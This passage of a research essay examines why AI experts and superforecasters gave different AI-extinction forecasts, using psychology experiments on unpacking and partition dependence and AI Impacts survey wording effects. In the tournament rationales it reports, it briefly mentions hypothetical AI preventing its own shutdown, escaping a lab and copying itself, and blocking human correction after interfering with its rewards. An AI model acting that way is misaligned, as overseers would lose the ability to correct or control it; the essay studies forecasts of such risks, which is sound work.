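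The formula shows how such lists could create a disagreement. Suppose two forecasters each start with one unit of support for extinction and 99 for survival, so both would say 1%. One considers engineered disease, nuclear war and attacks on supply chains, which raises her support for extinction to 3, and she now says 2.9%. The other considers ways people might notice and stop a dangerous AI, which doubles her support for survival, and she says 0.5%. Their forecasts differ by a factor of almost six. If both had considered both lists, they would both have said 1.5%, so the whole gap comes from the difference in lists. These numbers are invented to illustrate the hypothesis, and no experiment has shown that experts and superforecasters list different things.

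*Medicine in words and numbers*, a survey that used medical vignettes, found totals above 100% on both verbal and numerical scales, and longer lists made the excess larger. Redelmeier and colleagues also found that a list can change what people do. They described a patient with a fever and headache to medical students. Of the students who read five possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% of those who read only that it might be sinusitis.

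### Missing branches

A *fault tree* sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. Its branches included the ignition, the fuel system and vandalism, with a last branch for all other problems. Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

Some participants saw a tree with several of the main branches missing. They should have counted all the missing faults under "all other problems", but they counted far too few there. Both students and garage mechanics made this mistake, though the mechanics made it less severely.

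The study also found that splitting one branch into two made that type of fault seem more important, while adding detail to the tree had only small effects. So describing in detail how AI might start a pandemic could affect a forecast less than counting pandemics as two routes instead of one.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased when given an incomplete tree, but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. An AI expert can probably think of more routes to extinction than a superforecaster can, and a superforecaster who has thought of three might leave too little probability for the rest.

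That would make the superforecasters' forecasts too low, but the experiments can't establish that this happened. Fischhoff and colleagues knew what was missing from the short tree because they had drawn the full one, but nobody has a full tree for AI extinction. Some of the routes experts list might be impossible, in which case a forecaster who hadn't thought of them would be closer to the truth.

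### Spreading probability over categories

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005) explain much of the fault-tree result differently. They argue that people start by giving every category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Someone given seven branches starts with a seventh for each, while someone given four starts with a quarter. They call this *partition dependence*. Across five studies, they found that it was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading decision analysts were susceptible.

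A small change of wording can produce this effect, as Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in 2003. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. Some had to give the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. Others had to give the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The questions mean the same thing, but the first suggests two possibilities and the second suggests seven. The table shows the median answers to the five probability questions. An "even split" is the probability someone would give if they treated the suggested possibilities as equally likely.

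| Question | Two-way wording: even split | Two-way wording: median | Many-way wording: even split | Many-way wording: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hottest day of the week | 50% | 23.75% | 14% | 15% |
| Sports | 50% | 20% | 14% | 15% |
| Business, one of 30 stocks | 50% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Weather, five of seven days | 50% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| A candidate getting a job offer | 50% | 70% | 10% | 50% |

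Every median was higher under the wording with the higher even split, although the difference for the stock question wasn't statistically significant. The job question is the closest to real forecasting, because participants had some evidence from reading part of a recommendation letter. The medians under its two wordings still differed by 20 percentage points.

The original studies had between 20 and 74 people in each condition. In the replication, most of the effects were smaller and one disappeared. Participants also chose between two rewards, the riskier of which depended on an uncertain event. In 2003, 23% chose the riskier option under the two-way wording and 11% under the many-way wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. Perhaps the wording changes people's estimates more than what they would bet on, though the new participants, unlike the original ones, had no chance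 of receiving the reward they chose.

Forecasters may also start by giving each outcome an equal probability when they judge the stages of a chain of events. In *Partition–Edit–Count*, Fox and Levav give evidence that people usually estimate conditional probabilities by dividing the possibilities into equal cases, crossing out those that the new information rules out and counting what remains. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether an AI that has escaped human control would go on to kill everyone. If she pictures only two cases, that it does or doesn't, she starts from 50%. If she adds a third, in which it takes power but leaves people alive, she starts from one third. Forecasters who know least about what such a system would do are likely to stay closest to their starting estimates.

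### Lists that lower a judgment

Unpacking an event sometimes lowers its judged probability. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) compared questions about death from disease with versions that began with examples. Starting with heart disease, cancer and stroke made little difference. Starting with pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, followed by "any other disease", lowered the probability people gave. People seem to judge a category partly by the examples in front of them, so unlikely examples make the whole category seem less likely. A list of AI risks that opens with swarms of microscopic robots might therefore lower a skeptic's forecast, even though one that opens with engineered disease would leave it unchanged or raise it.

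People can also judge an event less likely when each way it could happen is given its own small probability. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor told some participants that everyone had a 58% chance of getting an infection from a flea bite. They told others how the 58% was divided among seven kinds of flea, none of which accounted for more than about a tenth of people. The second group thought infection was less likely. Karmarkar and Kupor found similar results in all 13 of their experiments. They called this the *Unlikelihood Effect* and suggested that small probabilities make people think "unlikely".

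Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, traced the effect at least partly to an arithmetic mistake. In the original data, most people who saw the seven fleas had given answers near 58%, but a small group had given very low ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers, they found that some had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them. The effect was large among participants whose explanations didn't mention the 58%, and there was no detectable effect among those who did mention it.

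This kind of confusion would lower a group's average much more than its median, and the tournament's headline figures are medians. It's also unlikely that many superforecasters averaged probabilities they should have added. The larger difference is that participants in the flea experiment received the route probabilities from someone else, whereas people in most unpacking studies produce their own. A forecaster who writes 1% beside each of ten routes has to accept a total of about 10%, but someone who only skims her list may remember just that each route is unlikely.

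### Judging a chain as a whole

Yudkowsky's warning about the multiple-stage fallacy might suggest that people naturally underestimate long chains. The experiments on chains found the opposite.

Maya Bar-Hillel (1973) gave people a choice of bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row, with replacement, from a bag that was 90% red. Most people preferred the seven draws, although that bet has only a 48% chance of winning (0.9^7). They also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, which has a 52% chance. The usual explanation is that people start from the probability of drawing red once, 90% or 10%, and adjust it too little.

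People can even judge a chain to be more likely than one of its parts. *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* recounts the example of Linda. After reading a description of her, most people say she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is called the *conjunction fallacy*, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman also tested professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. The other group gave a higher estimate for a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations.

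Psychologists have no generally accepted explanation for the effect, according to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, which groups the proposed explanations into three families: people judge by how well the description fits, they misunderstand the wording, or they use rules of thumb that work well in noisy real-life settings. Misunderstanding is a plausible explanation for Linda, since people who see both options might read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". It explains the forecasters' answers less well, because each group saw only one version of the question.

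Participants in these experiments judged the whole chain at once, without multiplying the probabilities of its stages. A forecaster who judges a detailed story about AI escaping from a laboratory, copying itself and building a weapon as a whole could therefore overestimate its probability. If she instead multiplies stage by stage, the errors Yudkowsky describes can make her estimate too low. Whether a long chain produces a low estimate therefore depends on whether the forecaster multiplies and how she judges the stages.

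People made the opposite errors when an event could happen by any of several routes. Bar-Hillel's participants underestimated the chance that at least one of seven unlikely events would happen, but participants in the unpacking experiments overestimated small chances when they judged them one by one.

### One mechanism for both errors

A single process could make chains too low and lists too high. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* builds on an earlier model in which people judge a probability by imagining *N* cases and counting how often the event happens. Since a few imagined cases are poor evidence, they then pull the answer towards 50%. If *p* is the probability that a very large number of imagined cases would give, and *a* is the strength of the pull, the average estimate is:

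estimate = (N × p + a) / (N + 2a)

With eight imagined cases and a pull of 1, this comes to 0.8*p* + 0.1. Suppose a forecaster would give each of five separate routes to a disaster 2% if she could imagine enough cases. She writes 11.6% for each, which adds up to 58%. If she had judged the disaster as a whole, she would have said 18%. Each extra route adds *a* / (*N* + 2*a*) to the total, here 10 points, so the four extra routes produce the 40-point difference.

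The forecaster's estimate for a whole chain comes out too low when the stages are likely and too high when they are unlikely. If six stages should each be assigned 95%, their product should be 73.5%, but she writes 86% for each and gets 40%. If three stages should each be assigned 10%, their product should be 0.1%, but she writes 18% for each and gets almost 0.6%.

The model also explains why the medical students' answers about survival and death added up to about 100%, because with two possibilities the pulls cancel out. It fits the four prognoses less well. For those to total 164%, the pull would have to be strong enough to keep the average answer for each prognosis at 32% or higher, but the doctors gave death in hospital 14%. Similarly, a forecaster whose answers couldn't fall below 10% couldn't have given the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. The model may still be right about the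 direction of the errors, but the sizes in these examples shouldn't be taken as estimates for the tournament.

### Scenario exercises with political experts

Most of these participants were students, members of the public or doctors. Philip Tetlock, who later helped develop reciprocal scoring, tested unpacking on political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ideas and don't fully trust any of them. Foxes were generally better forecasters.

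Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, including whether Quebec would leave Canada. Breaking the possible futures into more specific scenarios raised their probabilities until the totals went well above 100%. Foxes were more affected than hedgehogs. A hedgehog can dismiss a scenario that contradicts her theory, but a fox can usually see how each scenario might happen and gives it some probability, so her probabilities for the whole list add up to more than 100%.

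This complicates the idea that lists of routes inflate the experts' forecasts of AI extinction. A list might move superforecasters more than AI experts, because superforecasters tend to think like foxes and experts who have worried about AI for years have already seen most of the routes on it. If so, giving both groups the same list would close some of the gap, mainly by raising the superforecasters' forecasts. That wouldn't show that the higher forecasts were better, since the experts who moved most in Tetlock's exercises made the larger mistake.

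### Whether splitting a question improves accuracy

Some experiments tested whether splitting a problem into parts brings people closer to a known answer. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong (1994) had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by multiplying several smaller estimates. Splitting the problem helped when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, such as a number in the billions that most people find hard to judge. On other problems, it often made the estimates worse.

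Errors in separate parts partly cancel out if they are independent. Suppose direct guesses are typically wrong by a factor of 10. Splitting the quantity into three parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 2, gives a product that is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. If each part is typically wrong by a factor of 5, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 16, which is worse than the direct guess. Errors that all go the same way don't cancel, so three parts that are each too low by a factor of 2 make the product too low by a factor of 8.

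Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin (1993) studied a task closer to forecasting. Their participants gave probability distributions for uncertain quantities, either directly or after breaking each quantity into parts. Decomposition didn't make the distributions more accurate or better calibrated.

The benefit that MacGregor and Armstrong found for other uncertain problems may not extend to AI extinction. Their participants could split an unfamiliar quantity into familiar ones, like a country's population and how much each person uses, but the stages of an AI catastrophe are hardly more familiar than the catastrophe itself. A forecaster who is too optimistic about people's ability to control AI is likely to be too optimistic at several stages, so her errors won't cancel.

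### Predictions for AI forecasts

Suppose AI experts reached 3% by thinking of many routes to extinction, while superforecasters reached 0.38% by multiplying cautious probabilities along a chain. If both groups worked through the same list of routes, the superforecasters' median should rise and the experts' should stay roughly the same, because the experts had already made such a list. If both worked through the same chain, the experts' median should fall and the superforecasters' should hardly change. The gap would shrink either way, toward the experts' original estimate in the first case and the superforecasters' in the second. If both medians moved by the same factor, the two groups probably hadn't structured the problem differently.

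The laboratory results make these predictions reasonable but give little indication of how large the shifts would be. Participants in the experiments mostly gave probabilities between 5% and 75%, often after a few minutes' thought. A 20-point shift on a question about a job offer can't carry over to a forecast of 0.38%, and it isn't clear whether the comparable change would be a fraction of a percentage point or a factor of three. Tournament participants also had months to think, and opponents who would point out a route to extinction they had missed. On the other hand, knowledge weakens partition dependence, so the effect may persist because nobody has experience of human extinction.

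Like hedging towards 50%, partition dependence could make a matched structure look more successful than it was. Suppose both groups have to divide 100% among four outcomes, one of which is extinction from AI, and everyone's answer gives 90% weight to their own opinion and 10% to an even split of 25% each. The experts' 3% becomes 5.2%, and the superforecasters' 0.38% becomes 2.8%. The gap ratio falls from 7.9 to 1.8, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. The absolute difference falls only slightly, from 2.6 to 2.4 percentage points.

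## Surveys that varied the form of AI questions

The laboratory experiments tested how wording affects judgments about car faults and diagnoses. The closest equivalent for AI is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project. It has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. AI Impacts sends most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents so that it can try several versions of the same question, according to the *FAQ* on its methods.

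### Tasks and occupations

In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers answered the third survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report asking in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything.

One version, which 1,714 people answered, was about *high-level machine intelligence*, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other version, with 774 answers, was about *full automation of labor*, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Before answering it, respondents estimated when AI would be able to do the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. In both versions, respondents were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone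 adopted it.

The combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines doing every task (high-level machine intelligence) and in 2116 for machines doing every occupation (full automation). This 69-year gap is strange because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

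The job questions work a little like stages, because full automation requires every occupation to become automatable. They aren't strictly a decomposition, since nobody combined the answers and respondents still forecast the final outcome directly. Support theory would predict a later date for full automation from respondents who answer the job questions first, because thinking about surgeons and then choosing the job that seems hardest to automate brings to mind more reasons to answer "not yet".

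Grace and colleagues mention this as one of several possible explanations and say they don't know what causes the gap. Only the task version told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so people who answered the other version may have allowed for disruption. Some may have thought that only occupations involve physical work. Others may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined companies replacing their workers. In those last two cases, the two groups would have been forecasting different events.

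A survey could test the first explanation by asking half the respondents the job questions before the task question. If their date for the task question moved from 2047 towards 2116, thinking about particular jobs would be the cause.

Readers can easily mistake a difference in definitions for an effect of wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect. But it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, a much lower bar than the definition respondents read. If respondents had read the review's definition, a gap of several decades could have been reasonable.

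### What the 69 years measure

The gap in dates also makes the difference of opinion look larger than it is. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance by one year and a 50% chance by another. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve reached 50% in 2047.

The date when an average forecast like this reaches 50% can jump when only a few people change their minds. Suppose 51 out of 100 people are sure that full automation will come by 2050, and the other 49 are sure it will take a thousand years. The average reaches 50% by 2050. If two people in the first group switch to the second, it doesn't reach 50% for a thousand years. In the actual survey, the forecasts for tasks and occupations were much closer together at lower probabilities. The combined forecast reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

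The later dates also depend on extrapolation. As Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the analysts have to decide how to fit the curves and combine them. Half the respondents gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so 2116 is more than four decades beyond the last year they considered.

The gap persisted in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The new dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The article adds that the survey's organisers are still unsure why the dates differ. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published dates, and each waiting time is counted from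 the year of the survey.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

People who answer about occupations still expect to wait about four times as long as people who answer about tasks. The gap in years has almost halved because both waits have shortened by a similar proportion as AI has improved.

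### Giving years or giving probabilities

Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the answer while keeping the definition the same. Half the respondents were given future years and estimated a probability for each. The other half were given probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated a year for each. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence arriving within 34 years, while those who gave years put the same chance on it arriving within 17 years.

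This is the cleanest of these comparisons because both groups were asked about the same event and neither worked through examples first. Changing the form of the answer doubled the expected wait. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so AI Impacts uses both and weights them equally. It did this for both tasks and occupations, so the form of the answer can't explain the 69-year gap between them.

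The tournament asked for probabilities by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and in these surveys that form of question leads to later dates. If it has a similar effect on questions about risk, it may have lowered everyone's forecasts somewhat, without necessarily changing the gap between the groups.

### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts also varied its question about extinction, giving each respondent one of three versions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

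| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Answers to the second version should have been no higher than answers to the first. If people can't control advanced AI and this causes their extinction, then AI advances have caused their extinction. The first version also covers deliberate misuse and anything else that might go wrong. Yet the second version got higher answers, as it had in 2022, when the medians were also 10% for the second version and 5% for the first.

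Based on the spread of the 2023 answers, chance alone would produce a difference in means this large less than 1% of the time. The difference looks like another case of the conjunction fallacy. Mentioning loss of control gives people a specific story to judge, and that story seems more likely to them than the vaguer event that includes it.

This effect looks larger in the medians than in the means, which differ by a factor of only 1.2. Many people answer with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a median can double when a fairly small share of respondents move from one to the other.

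Adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Most researchers may think that AI will cause extinction within a century if it ever does, or they may have hardly noticed the limit. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations because different people answered the two versions.

Nearly all the respondents also answered a fourth question, in which they assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%.

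The means are hard to reconcile. Assuming that the technology arrives removes a stage at which the disaster might fail to happen, and "extremely bad" covers more than extinction or disempowerment. Both changes should raise the probability. A weaker AI could also cause extinction, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, but few people would attribute most of the risk to that. A plausible cause of the mismatch is partition dependence, in which people's estimates depend on how a question divides up the possible outcomes. A yes-or-no question about extinction suggests 50% as a starting point, while a list of outcomes that must add up to 100% suggests a lower one.

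AI Impacts emphasises that all four questions got medians of 5% or 10%, and concludes that the typical researcher's concern doesn't depend on a particular wording. The medians support that conclusion, but they aren't comparable with the tournament's 3%, because the tournament counted only extinction. AI Impacts also included disempowerment because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, and it admits that literal extinction may account for only a small share of people's answers.

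The 2024 answers were higher. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the general version, double the median of about a year earlier, with the same wording. The mean for all three versions together was 18.2%. This combined figure can't be used to tell whether naming a cause raised the answers again, because in 2023 the loss-of-control version had raised the average and the 100-year version had lowered it.

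### Percentages and odds

An experiment with the public produced a much larger shift. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about the risks in the tournament. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 2% from AI and 5% from all causes, and both figures were between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then filled in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. Their median fell to 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, 600,000 times lower than before, and to 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes.

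Both versions of the question asked about the same event, and neither divided extinction into stages. The institute added the examples and replaced percentages with odds at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. The same people also answered twice, and seeing a question again might change some answers by itself, though it is very unlikely to change them by a factor of 600,000.

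The respondents may not have changed their minds about AI. Their median estimate of the risk from AI was about two fifths of their median estimate of the total risk the first time, and half the second time. Both medians fell sharply, but their ratio stayed nearly the same. It seems that people had a rough sense of which risks were larger and took the scale of their answers from the survey.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger describes a further test in which the researchers removed the least likely examples. Several people turned out to be choosing the smallest number on the list. He says they might be badly calibrated, or might just mean that the risk is very low. If they just mean that the risk is very low, neither 2% nor "1 in 30 million" is their real estimate.

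AI Impacts doubts that this problem undermines its own surveys. It argues that someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole percentage would presumably write 0% or 1%, not 5%. But the college graduates had given 5% for extinction from all causes before they gave 1 in 15 million, so people evidently can write a figure like 5% for a risk that they would otherwise put far below 1%.

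Its second argument is better. If examples of rare events lastingly lowered people's estimates, researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI would probably have seen such examples and would give lower estimates than their colleagues, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This isn't conclusive, since people who find the risk alarming are more likely to keep thinking about it. AI Impacts also points out that the drop has been observed only once, and that lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate.

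### From one population to two

All these studies measured how far a change in the question moves one population. The gap between two populations depends on how far it moves each of them:

new gap ratio = old gap ratio × (change in the experts' median / change in the superforecasters' median)

Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the list of rare events on superforecasters or experts. If the list lowered the experts' 3% by a factor of 100 and the superforecasters' 0.38% by a factor of 10, the estimates would be 0.03% and 0.038%, and the gap would nearly disappear. If the experts kept to their established views and only the superforecasters moved, the ratio would rise from 7.9 to 79. The public's very large shift is compatible with either result.

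Both groups' estimates would probably change less than the public's did, because their medians for AI extinction by 2030 were 0.02% and 0.0001%, so neither group was limited to whole percentages. The groups might still use small numbers differently, in which case part of the gap between them could come from what each means by "very unlikely" and have nothing to do with stages.

The loss-of-control question gives a rough idea of how much a specific path might matter. Suppose AI experts picture people losing control when they hear "extinction from AI", while superforecasters judge the general description. If this raised the experts' median by a factor of 2, the increase seen in the AI Impacts survey's median, it would account for about a third of the tournament gap on a log scale. A factor of 1.2, the increase in that survey's mean, would account for about a tenth. The remaining ratio between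 the two groups' medians would be between 4 and 6.6.

That calculation assumes that the two groups picture different things, which a survey of only AI researchers can't establish. It also assumes that the effect of naming one cause indicates the effect of naming a whole set of stages. The occupation questions come closest to a series of stages in these surveys, but they used a different definition and a different assumption about scientific progress.

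## What the tournament's own records show

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the XPT's records cover both experts and superforecasters. Teams explained their forecasts in writing, participants answered further questions after the tournament, and the institute later put some of their forecasts into two models of AI progress.

### The stages in the team rationales

Hadshar sorted the arguments in the teams' written rationales into six groups, each roughly matching a stage. The first two groups were central to the discussion.

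| Question | Arguments for a lower forecast | Arguments for a higher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Will advanced AI arrive in time? | Current methods may reach their limits, and past predictions were too optimistic | Recent progress has been fast and has often beaten predictions |
| Could it kill so many people? | The logistics are very hard, and people would defend themselves | It could use disease, nuclear weapons, supply chains or some new technology |
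| Would it have a reason to? | AI won't have ill intent, and space has more resources than Earth | It might want to prevent a shutdown, or use up what people need to live |
| Would it emerge suddenly? | None listed | AI might improve itself, and some recent abilities appeared unexpectedly |
| Would it be misaligned? | Safety research is growing, and AI may help with it | Safety research is falling behind, and there may be few chances to get it right |
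| Would people give it power? | People will see the danger and regulate AI | Handing over control will be efficient |

Forecasters could treat most of these as stages in a chain and multiply their probabilities. Sudden emergence is an exception because extinction doesn't strictly require it, though it would make other stages more likely. Some teams argued that if AI improved very quickly, developers would get few chances to make it safe and people would struggle to stay in control. Carlsmith advises forecasters to treat this kind of underlying fact as a separate stage. Forecasters with low estimates may have neglected sudden emergence or dealt with it when discussing how soon AI would arrive.

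The table is only weak evidence that superforecasters multiply the probabilities of steps in a chain while experts add up the probabilities of separate routes, because people arguing about almost any event would produce a similar table. Most of the arguments for lower forecasts do describe obstacles, and the arguments for higher forecasts include many ways to kill people. One team remarked that a single careless developer would be enough. But someone who thinks an event won't happen will mention obstacles whether or not she used them to calculate her forecast.

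The rationales also rarely show which group made which argument. Hadshar sorted the arguments by whether they supported a higher or lower forecast, and few of the quotations identify a speaker. In one exception, a team credits its AI expert with arguing that an AI which interfered with its own rewards would probably be catastrophic, because it would have to stop people from correcting it.

Forecasters mostly disagreed about the same stages, regardless of who was on each side. For example, one team saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, because nuclear war involves delays that make very fast decisions useless. Another team replied, in effect, that armed forces already want to respond faster to a suspected attack and might wrongly trust AI to make fewer mistakes.

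Some people with low forecasts had considered the routes to extinction and thought each was unlikely. One team discussed engineered proteins and new pathogens in its rationale and objected to both. It said that creating a pathogen would take many laboratory experiments, and that an AI might need help from the people it was trying to kill. In the fault-tree experiments, by contrast, people failed to notice that branches were missing.

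If overlooked routes to extinction had caused much of the gap between the two groups, reading these lists should have raised the low forecasts, but both groups' forecasts hardly changed. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but not very strongly, because forecasters didn't have to give a probability for each route, and one participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion.

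### Where the structures did differ

The rationales contain at least one disagreement about which stages are necessary. One team thought that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and that uncontacted tribes alone may number ten thousand. A third team compared people in remote places to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. On this view, extinction requires an AI that specifically aims to kill everyone.

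Other forecasters thought extinction could be a side effect. An AI might reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, or cool the planet to keep its computers running well. Their chain has no stage at which the AI decides to kill everyone, and that could change a forecast a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance that AI takes control of the world and a 5% chance that it then sets out to kill everyone. Her total is 0.1%. If she came to think there was a further 20% chance that, once in control, it would kill everyone as a side effect, her total would rise to 0.5%.

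Teams also differed over whether a catastrophe requires AGI. One thought it probably does, while another listed dangers from narrower systems used in weapons, energy, finance and the food supply. The rationales can't show how many people held each view, or whether experts held either view more often than superforecasters did.

Some participants split the risk into explicit stages. In a comment on Hadshar's post, one recalled, without having checked their notes, that about an eighth of their group had put their own numbers into Carlsmith's model. The background material for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, and another commenter pointed out that four of them were exactly 5%. The commenter suspected that the experts had stayed close to that figure and that the superforecasters had been less influenced by it.

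*Variation in the extinction risk predictions* counts the forecasts of exactly zero in four sets of the tournament's extinction forecasts. In each set, between five and eight superforecasters gave a zero, and they accounted for at least two thirds of the zeros. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so these superforecasters can't have multiplied cautious probabilities unless they rounded the result.

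Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, guessed that about half of the disagreement he saw was about how powerful AI would become this century. In remarks quoted below Hadshar's post, he says many superforecasters thought recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. His main success in persuading anyone was with someone who saw no way for an AI to understand causality. That person began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey referred him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes.

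McCluskey would have preferred to debate a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. But the organisers asked people to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions out of 59 and encouraged them to look at more. So although the groups had plenty of time together, the tournament didn't require them to work through the same stages.

### From catastrophe to extinction

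The main questions contain one split that all the forecasters shared, between catastrophe and extinction. In the earlier calculation for 2100, the groups disagreed mostly about catastrophe. The pattern is less clear for the other two dates. All the figures below are calculated from Hadshar's medians, and the last column uses the logarithm method.

| Date | Extinction given catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction given catastrophe: AI experts | Ratio for catastrophe | Ratio for extinction given catastrophe | Share of the gap due to catastrophe |
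|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 5.7% | 35 | 5.7 | 67% |
| 2050 | 4.1% | 22% | 6.8 | 5.4 | 53% |
| 2100 | 18% | 25% | 5.6 | 1.4 | 84% |

For 2050, almost half of the gap comes from the last step, possibly because the two groups disagree about when AI will become powerful. The superforecasters may expect an AI catastrophe before 2050 to involve fairly weak systems, for example one that helps to start a war, and to leave many survivors. The experts may expect that some systems could kill everyone by then. For 2100, both groups would be imagining powerful AI, and their figures for the last step are close together.

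Oddly, the most common argument against extinction concerns a step on which the groups nearly agree for 2100. Some forecasters also applied the argument to the earlier step, since killing 10% of humanity is hard too. But the superforecasters didn't think the last step was nearly impossible for AI. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, which implies that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes would end in extinction. Their figure for AI catastrophes was nearly ten times as high.

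### Forecasts that assume AGI

After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely human extinction would be if AGI or TAI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. It defined TAI by its economic effect, counting it as having arrived if world output in a year was more than 15% above the highest output of any earlier year.

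The answers came from 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. The table's first row gives the tournament forecasts of the people who later took the survey, including 21 of the experts, so its figures differ from the headline 0.38% and 3%. The last two columns are calculated from the medians.

| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
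| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| By 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| By 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 |
| By 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 |
| By 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 | 2 |

Assuming that AGI had arrived reduced the ratio between the groups' forecasts only from 8.9 to 6, which leaves about four fifths of the gap on a log scale. Assuming TAI removed about half of the gap on that scale. If the groups disagreed mainly about whether AGI would arrive, assuming its arrival should have removed most of the gap. In percentage points, the gap grew a lot under the AGI assumption and hardly at all under the TAI assumption.

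The two assumptions have different effects because the groups disagreed much more about TAI. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and a 3.75% chance of TAI. The AI experts in the survey gave 20% and 15%. The experts' estimate was about 1.5 times the superforecasters' for AGI and 4 times for TAI. McCluskey's guess that half of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become fits the TAI figures much better than the AGI ones.

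The groups look closer still under a third definition. Tournament participants forecast whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists. Among those who later took the survey, the median forecast was about 75% for superforecasters and 87% for AI experts, though only five AI experts answered. How much of the gap comes from the arrival of advanced AI therefore depends on how arrival is defined.

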